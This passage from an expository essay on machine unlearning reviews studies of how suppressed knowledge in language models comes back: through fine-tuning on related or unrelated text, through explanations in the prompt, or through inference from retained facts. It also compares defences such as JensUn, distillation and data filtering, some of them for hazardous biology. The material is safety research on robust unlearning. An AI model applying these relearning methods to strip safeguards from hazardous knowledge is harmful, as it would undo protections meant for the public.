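Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the stock wording of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name that follows. Unlearning lowered the probability of the stock wording more than that of the name. Fine-tuning on similar questions restored the wording, and the name came back with it. To prevent this, they had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. The names didn't return after 50 unlearning steps, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge.

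This matters for the Python novice because all its questions were multiple-choice and many came from websites with a repetitive style. Training it on correct answers to multiple-choice questions about history might have restored some of its Python score. Song and colleagues also retrained the novice with LoRA. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, LoRA brought back forgotten material faster than training all the weights.

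In some experiments, fine-tuning on unrelated text does not restore the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that when models had been unlearned with methods related to RMU, fine-tuning them on a few examples from the forget set, or on related ones, fully restored the lost knowledge, but irrelevant examples did not. The unlearning method may explain why the experiments disagree. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular words, and any text with similar wording can raise it again. RMU disturbs the activations that the topic produces, and training on text about other topics may not undo that disturbance.

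### A method that resists relearning

The strongest evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge a model gained in its original training comes from JensUn, the "No idea" method of Singh and colleagues. They tested it on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland).

They scored the answers strictly. If a model correctly answered any of 15 rewordings of a question, with or without other questions and answers before it, they counted it as knowing the fact. The original model knew 76% of the facts by this standard. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models either on 200 unrelated questions and answers or on the retain set, which covered neighbouring topics such as other space missions and volcanic eruptions:

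| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 unlearning steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 unlearning steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Fine-tuning on unrelated questions brought back most of the knowledge that gradient difference had hidden but hardly affected RMU, which fits the explanation based on the unlearning method. JensUn resisted fine-tuning on the retain set only when unlearning ran longer than the default 200 steps. With the default, it did no better than RMU.

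In a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, the researchers retrained a JensUn model on the right answers for two of the five topics, then asked it the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The final score of 15% is about a fifth of the original model's 76%, a far lower recovery rate than Deeb and Roger found. Guessing contributes little to these scores, because the questions ask for specific names, dates and places and aren't multiple choice.

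The model still answered general requests almost as well as the original, so damage to its overall ability is unlikely to explain the low recovery.

There are still reasons for caution. Retraining on two topics may do little to reveal facts about three others if unlearning suppressed each topic separately. Singh and colleagues did test recovery within one topic, Salem, but on a very small sample. Retraining on 10 questions brought back 1 of the other 10. They varied the length of retraining but tried only one learning rate, whereas Deeb and Roger tried six. With a wider search, Deeb and Roger restored the accuracy of a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, to that of the original model after fine-tuning.

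Singh and colleagues also chose obscure topics, which are less entangled with other knowledge than Python's lists and loops are. It is unknown whether JensUn could remove basic Python as thoroughly.

### Models that never had the knowledge

Models that never learned the material are a baseline for these results. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, after filtering out text on a hazardous area of biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version they removed every flagged document, and in another they first ran some of them through a small classifier. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

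The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. These models resisted learning it much better than models that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed. The researchers report that other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not change what the filtered models knew about the subject. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted topic. Scrambling activations is therefore not a reliable defence against fine-tuning on unrelated text if the fine-tuning goes on long enough.

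O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training text. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. Wrong answers about Python could similarly keep a model familiar with the vocabulary of the subject it is meant to forget.

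Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model can behave exactly like one that never learned something and still have the knowledge. They trained small models from scratch, some on all four basic arithmetic operations and others on only addition and subtraction. A parallel experiment used English and Korean, with Korean as the language to forget.

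In one experiment, researchers took a model that knew all four arithmetic operations and trained it to match the answer probabilities of a model that had never learned multiplication or division. The match became almost perfect, with a KL divergence close to zero. They then trained both models on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps. The model that had once known these operations learned them much faster.

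This faster relearning is what Ebbinghaus called "savings", measured here against a never-trained model. Unlearning usually aims to bring a model close to a never-trained one, but that closeness doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The two models could answer every test question the same way and still differ in how fast they learn the material when taught.

Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the same never-trained model. The new model then learned multiplication and division about as slowly as the never-trained model. All three models had behaved alike before learning these skills, so the old model's advantage must have come from its weights.

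This suggested a way to remove knowledge more thoroughly. The researchers made a model unlearn multiplication and division by an ordinary method, then used distillation, training a new model with random weights to copy the first one's behaviour. The new model could pick up only what the old one still displayed. It relearned the two operations much more slowly than the unlearned model and, in some cases, nearly as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them.

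Distilling into a completely new model costs a lot of computing, so they also tried damaging the old one:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN

Here θ_old is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to replace. The damaged model is then repaired by training it to copy the unlearned one. A higher α destroys more hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained without the material, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing.

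The procedure worked less well on an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by almost 5% and did not clearly improve on other methods. The researchers think they gave the model too little training to repair the damage. Still, the arithmetic result is the most relevant one for simulated pupils, because multiplication and division are skills taught in school, whereas most other relearning studies concern facts.

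Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern on TOFU. When they fine-tuned models on the forget set, those that had unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" recovered quickly. Their own method, which rewards answers that a classifier can't trace to the forgotten author, slowed the recovery, but a never-trained model learned even more slowly. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that BLADE also does worse after fine-tuning on the forget set. Because the forget set contains the answers and there was no never-trained model for comparison, we can't tell whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the answers again.

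### What a pupil's progress measures

A student who teaches an unlearned pupil by writing its training text may get credit for knowledge the pupil already had. The pupil's gain is L + A, where L is what it learns from the lesson and A is the access to old knowledge that fine-tuning restores. A pupil that was never trained on that knowledge gains only L from the same lesson. Subtracting its gain from the unlearned pupil's gain therefore estimates A, provided that both pupils learn new material equally well.

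The extra gain would do little harm if it were the same for every student. A teacher could subtract it, and the students' ranking wouldn't change. But if almost any text restores the knowledge, a poor explanation may do nearly as much as a good one. With invented gains in percentage points, the result might look like this:

| Lesson | Never-trained pupil | Unlearned pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 20 | 32 |
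| Poor explanation | 5 | 27 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 0 | 22 |

The clear explanation improves the score of a pupil with nothing to remember by 15 points more than the poor one does, but the difference is only 5 points for the unlearned pupil. A student who explained badly would still see the unlearned pupil improve by 27 points, though any text would have produced 22 of them.

Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models would be a good place to measure the real figures:

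1. Take a model that learned all four operations and make it unlearn multiplication and division. Use a model that never learned them as the comparison.
2. Adjust the unlearning until both models have the same score on these operations and similar scores on everything else.
3. Fine-tune copies of each on a clear lesson about division, a poor one and unrelated text, with the same length and number of steps.
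4. Test them on new division problems in several formats, and on multiplication, which none of the lessons covered.

Equal starting scores matter because a gain of 20 points from a score of 30% may not mean the same as a gain of 20 points from 60%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes this point about unlearning methods and compares them at nearly identical accuracy. The multiplication test adapts Deeb and Roger's idea to a skill. Multiplication and division are related, so the never-trained pupil may also improve at multiplication after a lesson on division. If the unlearned pupil improves more, the difference would point to restored knowledge.

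The same comparison with an invented programming language could be falsely reassuring. The model would learn that language by fine-tuning, as it learned the invented birth years, and so might lose it more completely than it loses Python.

Song and colleagues could run a partial check on their existing novice. They could coach it on exception handling alone and see whether it also improved on unrelated concepts. They could also fine-tune another copy on correct answers to history questions in the same format. If that copy's Python score rose as much as the coached copy's, the coach's explanations would account for little of the improvement.

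Removing the knowledge completely could create a different problem: the pupil might learn too little from fine-tuning on a student's explanations for its progress to be graded. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted learning a missing subject from hundreds of millions of words of text, while a student's explanations might fill a few pages. Such a pupil may learn more from an explanation in the conversation, since the filtered models could use facts given in a prompt.

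## What explanation in conversation brings back

The fourth premise is that an unlearned pupil stays a novice until someone teaches it. Most teaching happens in conversation, and a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Song and colleagues fine-tuned their pupil on the coach's explanations, so their results don't show what the pupil could have learned from conversation alone.

A model computes each reply from its weights and the conversation so far. If a student writes that Python skips the right side of `and` when the left side is false, that sentence becomes part of the input for every later reply. The model can then apply the rule as it would apply the rules of a made-up game, even if its weights contain no trace of the Python rule. Researchers call this in-context learning.

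Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no unlearning method can stop a model from regaining a forgotten concept when someone explains it in conversation. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer makes a model forget tigers perfectly, it still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a one-sentence definition brings tigers back. The same definition would work on a model that had never heard of tigers. This worries Shumailov and colleagues because they are thinking about bomb-making, but a simulated pupil has to be able to use an explanation.

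The gain lasts only as long as the explanation stays in the input. The pupil's level during a lesson therefore depends on everything anyone writes, including things nobody meant to teach. For example, a student who pastes in a program to ask about its loop may also show the pupil the line `if marks and marks[0] == 100`. If the conversation grows longer than the model can read at once, the software has to drop or shorten the early messages, and the pupil may lose what it learned from them.

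When a new conversation starts, the pupil is a novice again, which suits a trainee teacher who wants to repeat a lesson. To make the lesson last without supplying the old conversation each time, the developer has to fine-tune the pupil on the lesson, which can also bring back knowledge that the lesson didn't contain.

### When unlearning also blocks the lesson

Some unlearning methods leave a model unable to use an explanation. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, made two small models forget 5% of TOFU's invented authors. They then asked about those authors, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt, and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 1. All six unlearning methods they tried made the models worse at using the facts. The results for three of them on Google's Gemma-2B-IT were:

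| Method | No facts in prompt | Facts in prompt | Facts in prompt, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The RMU model produced strings of meaningless syllables even when the prompt contained the answer. This makes sense, because RMU scrambles the activations whenever the topic comes up, including when the prompt explains it. UNDIAL trains the model towards a new set of answer probabilities instead of only making the old answer less likely. On the other model, Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL scored 0.97 with the facts in the prompt, compared with 0.84 for NPO and 0.05 for RMU, though it also forgot the least. Song and colleagues also train towards new answers, in their case three wrong ones, so their novice may still be teachable in conversation.

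The extra training adds a third loss to the usual two:

KL(p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c))

Here q is the question, c is the text containing the facts, p is the unlearned model's distribution and p₀ is the base model's. The loss is low when the unlearned model answers as the base model would after reading the same text.

That target is only partly suitable for a simulated pupil. The base model is an expert, so a pupil trained to match it might respond to one sentence about short-circuit evaluation with an expert's full account of the rule, which is the sudden jump from novice to expert that Yuan and colleagues warn against. Most of the prompts in this experiment contained the answer, so they tested reading more than learning. Peng and colleagues did not test conversations of several turns.

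### Twenty algorithms with three amounts of help

Zhao and colleagues, who first released their study in April 2026 and have since revised it, tested something harder than repeating a fact. They used judge-rewarded unlearning to suppress 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. The test of recovery worked as follows:

1. The model receives a programming task with a time limit that rules out slower methods. Each algorithm has eight versions of the task.
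2. The prompt contains no hint, a general hint or step-by-step guidance.
3. The model can run Python code before it submits a program. If the program fails, the same unlearned model, acting as a verifier, explains why without giving the solution, and the model tries again, for up to 20 rounds.
4. The researchers run 128 attempts for each algorithm and level of help, and check every accepted program by hand.

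The hand check caught a program that passed every automatic test but didn't meet the task's worst-case requirements. The program had to find the item that fills more than half of a list, and it did so by sampling 64 positions.

The average success rates, with those of the original models for comparison, were:

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, unlearned | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
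| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 80.7% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, unlearned | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 38.0% | 39.6% | 44.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, unlearned | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 80.3% | 83.3% | 84.3% |

An explanation in the prompt helps an unlearned model, and a detailed explanation helps far more than a general hint. Every attempt began with the same weights, so success in one attempt did not improve the next.

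The nine algorithms that never came back without hints include all six that a competitive programming site rates as harder. Of the 12 it rates as easier, only the Boyer–Moore majority vote never came back. This algorithm finds the item that fills more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and a counter. It takes only a few lines of code, and the original models solved the task in 63% to 96% of attempts.

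Feedback on failed programs helped the models persist but didn't give them new ideas. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without feedback, 30.1% with its own feedback and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model, but it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in each case. If a student tells a pupil only why its program is too slow, the pupil may therefore keep trying without finding the missing idea.

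### What a recovery shows

A model that recovers an algorithm may have reinvented it, remembered it or followed instructions in the prompt. These are hard to tell apart, as the cases of Strassen's and Dijkstra's algorithms show.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers, or matrices. The ordinary method splits each matrix into four blocks and needs eight multiplications of blocks. Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

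M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

Adding them cancels the term A₁₁B₂₂ and leaves A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which is the top-right block of the answer. Repeating the trick inside each block reduces the work for n × n matrices from about n³ to about n²·⁸¹.

The general hint suggests splitting the matrices and using fewer than eight multiplications, but doesn't say how. The unlearned Gemma model never succeeded with it. The step-by-step guidance lists all seven products and how to combine them, and the model succeeded 88.3% of the time by following these instructions. On average, step-by-step guidance also brought the unlearned models fairly close to the originals, as one would expect if both were working from the same text. A pupil should be able to follow instructions, but to test whether it understood them, a teacher would have to set a problem that the instructions don't already solve.

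Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one place to every other place on a road map. It repeatedly takes the unvisited place nearest the start and checks whether going through that place shortens the route to its neighbours. The "general" hint for this algorithm gives that whole procedure, so the two levels of help aren't comparable across algorithms.

Leftover memory is the more likely explanation for Dijkstra's algorithm. It was the hardest of the 20 algorithms to suppress, and the models still revealed it in 18% to 28% of their answers to test questions, compared with an average of 4% to 10% for all 20. Without hints, they recovered it in 8.6%, 55.5% and 88.3% of attempts. The highest figure was Gemma's, up from 52.3% before unlearning. Unlearning is very unlikely to have made Gemma better at using the algorithm. The original model may sometimes have avoided an algorithm it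 recognised because the task calls for a brand-new approach.

The models' reasoning also suggests that they were recalling the algorithm. In one successful attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first submitted a slower known algorithm, which ran out of time. It then worked out that it could meet the limit "if we don't use a heap", and searched all the remaining places for the nearest instead. A heap is a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest item, and common versions of Dijkstra's algorithm use one. The prompt listed Python's heap module among about 20 others but didn't connect it with the task. In a failed attempt, the same model considered handling places in order of their current distance, which is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm, but rejected this, attributing it to Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem. Unlearning seems to have damaged the link between the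 method and the problems it solves more than the method itself.

A model that fails to recover an algorithm hasn't necessarily forgotten it, either. Both Qwen models scored zero on Strassen's algorithm without hints before any unlearning, so only Gemma's fall from 60.9% to zero could be informative. But in a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged and kept models from writing algorithms' names by blocking the word pieces that begin them. Gemma's success with Strassen's algorithm fell to 0.8%, although the model still had everything it knew about the algorithm.

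Across four models, two of them larger, blocking names lowered average success by 23.2 percentage points, but the share of algorithms that a model solved at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that names help models retrieve what they have memorised. Part of the loss may arise because the blocked pieces also occur in ordinary words. The models' scores also fell by 3.7 points on a general programming test and 6.0 on a mathematics test. Unlearning can reduce success more than blocking a name does. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the majority-vote task 96.1% of the time with names blocked, but never after unlearning.

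If names work as cues, a teacher might bring back more of the model's knowledge than she explains, just by mentioning "short-circuit evaluation". A comparison conversation that names the rule without explaining it would show how much the name alone brings back.

There is little direct evidence of reinvention. Simple algorithms came back most often, but tutorials also cover them most, so memory would produce the same pattern. The failures are hard to interpret because the unlearning may have taught the models to avoid working the algorithm out as well as to avoid recalling it. During training, the judge withheld the reward from any answer that correctly described the algorithm's central mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. One training question asked how to find the shortest path when no road has a negative length, which is nearly the later task without the code.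 This possibility weakens the researchers' use of the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on inventiveness.

### Working a fact out again

A model can also recover a fact by inferring it from other facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

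Researchers made two language models forget 200 facts, then asked them about related facts. They used a stronger language model to judge whether anyone could infer the forgotten facts from the related ones the models had retained. In most cases, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective by this measure than when the researchers checked only the forgotten facts.

Methods that blocked inference tended to destroy knowledge of neighbouring facts. On a scale where 1 means the judge could no longer infer the facts, one version of gradient difference scored 0.904 on a Llama model, but only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. With LoRA, the same method scored 0.324 and preserved 99.3% of those answers. NPO with LoRA was a better compromise, scoring 0.585 and preserving 93.6%.

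*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a stricter goal, deep unlearning, which requires that nobody can deduce the target fact from the remaining facts using a given set of logical rules. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using this kind of removal to test whether models can make discoveries. A researcher would remove a result together with its "forget-closure", meaning its paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it and every chain of reasoning that leads to it. The model would then try to rederive the result from permitted axioms and tools, and the researcher would evaluate the attempt with a proof checker or hidden tests.

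Yang's proposal includes no experiment, and the closure has no natural boundary. Axioms that are enough to derive the result also support it, so the researcher has to decide which support to remove and which to keep as axioms. Zhao and colleagues built on Yang's idea but unlearned only the algorithms, not everything that supports them. One of the nine algorithms they never saw recovered without hints was Knuth–Morris–Pratt, a text-search algorithm that Yang had suggested as a first trial.

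Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, do remove supporting knowledge, but as little as possible. Their method searches a model for chains of facts that imply the target, and weights each fact by the model's confidence in it. It then chooses the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, called a minimum cut.

Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings. The model could deduce this from their having the same father, Arthur, or the same mother, Molly. Say, using invented numbers, that the model is 0.9 sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.6 sure that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 sure that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 sure that she is Ginny's. Removing the two facts about Ginny blocks both deductions, and the confidences of the removed facts add up to 1.3, compared with 3.0 if all four were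 removed.

The researchers tested this on 100 facts from the books. With NPO on the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5, the results were:

| What the model unlearned | Examples | Weakening of support | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target facts | 100 | 0.794 | 88.9% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.926 | 77.7% |
| Targets and all support found | 616 | 0.965 | 64.7% |

The minimum cut weakened the support more than unlearning only the targets did, for all five unlearning methods and both models tested. On Gemma4-31B, removing all the support with NPO changed every neighbouring answer and reduced a reasoning score to zero. The minimum cut left 90.0% of the neighbouring answers unchanged, about the same as unlearning only the targets (89.7%).

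Some of the improvement came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only set to 236 examples, its score with NPO rose to 0.893, closing three quarters of the gap to the minimum cut's score. With the other methods, the larger set closed between a third and about two thirds of the gap. A method that removes the supporting facts also has an advantage, because the score measures how confident the model remains in those facts, not whether it can work out the target.

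### The cost to a pupil who should keep the basics

Suppose a pupil has lost the rule about `and` but still knows that asking for the first item of an empty list causes an error. It also sees that the program with the empty `marks` list prints "carry on". Together, these facts imply that Python never evaluated the right side of the `and`.

A good teacher would use the same two facts. She would ask what happens when a program requests the first item of an empty list, have the pupil run the program, and ask why no error appeared. If the developer had removed the pupil's knowledge of list errors to stop it from inferring the rule, her questions would not help it work out the rule. The pupil would also lack knowledge that a beginner at this stage should have.

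A minimum cut could still be useful if the developer set the weights differently. Wang and colleagues base them on the model's confidence, which protects whatever the model knows best. For a simulated pupil, the developer could give a very high weight to anything the pupil has supposedly already studied, and a low weight to knowledge that few beginners have, such as how `&&` works in JavaScript. The cut would then remove the expert's shortcuts. If the model could still reach the rule using only the basics, the developer could leave that route open, since a human beginner might find it too.
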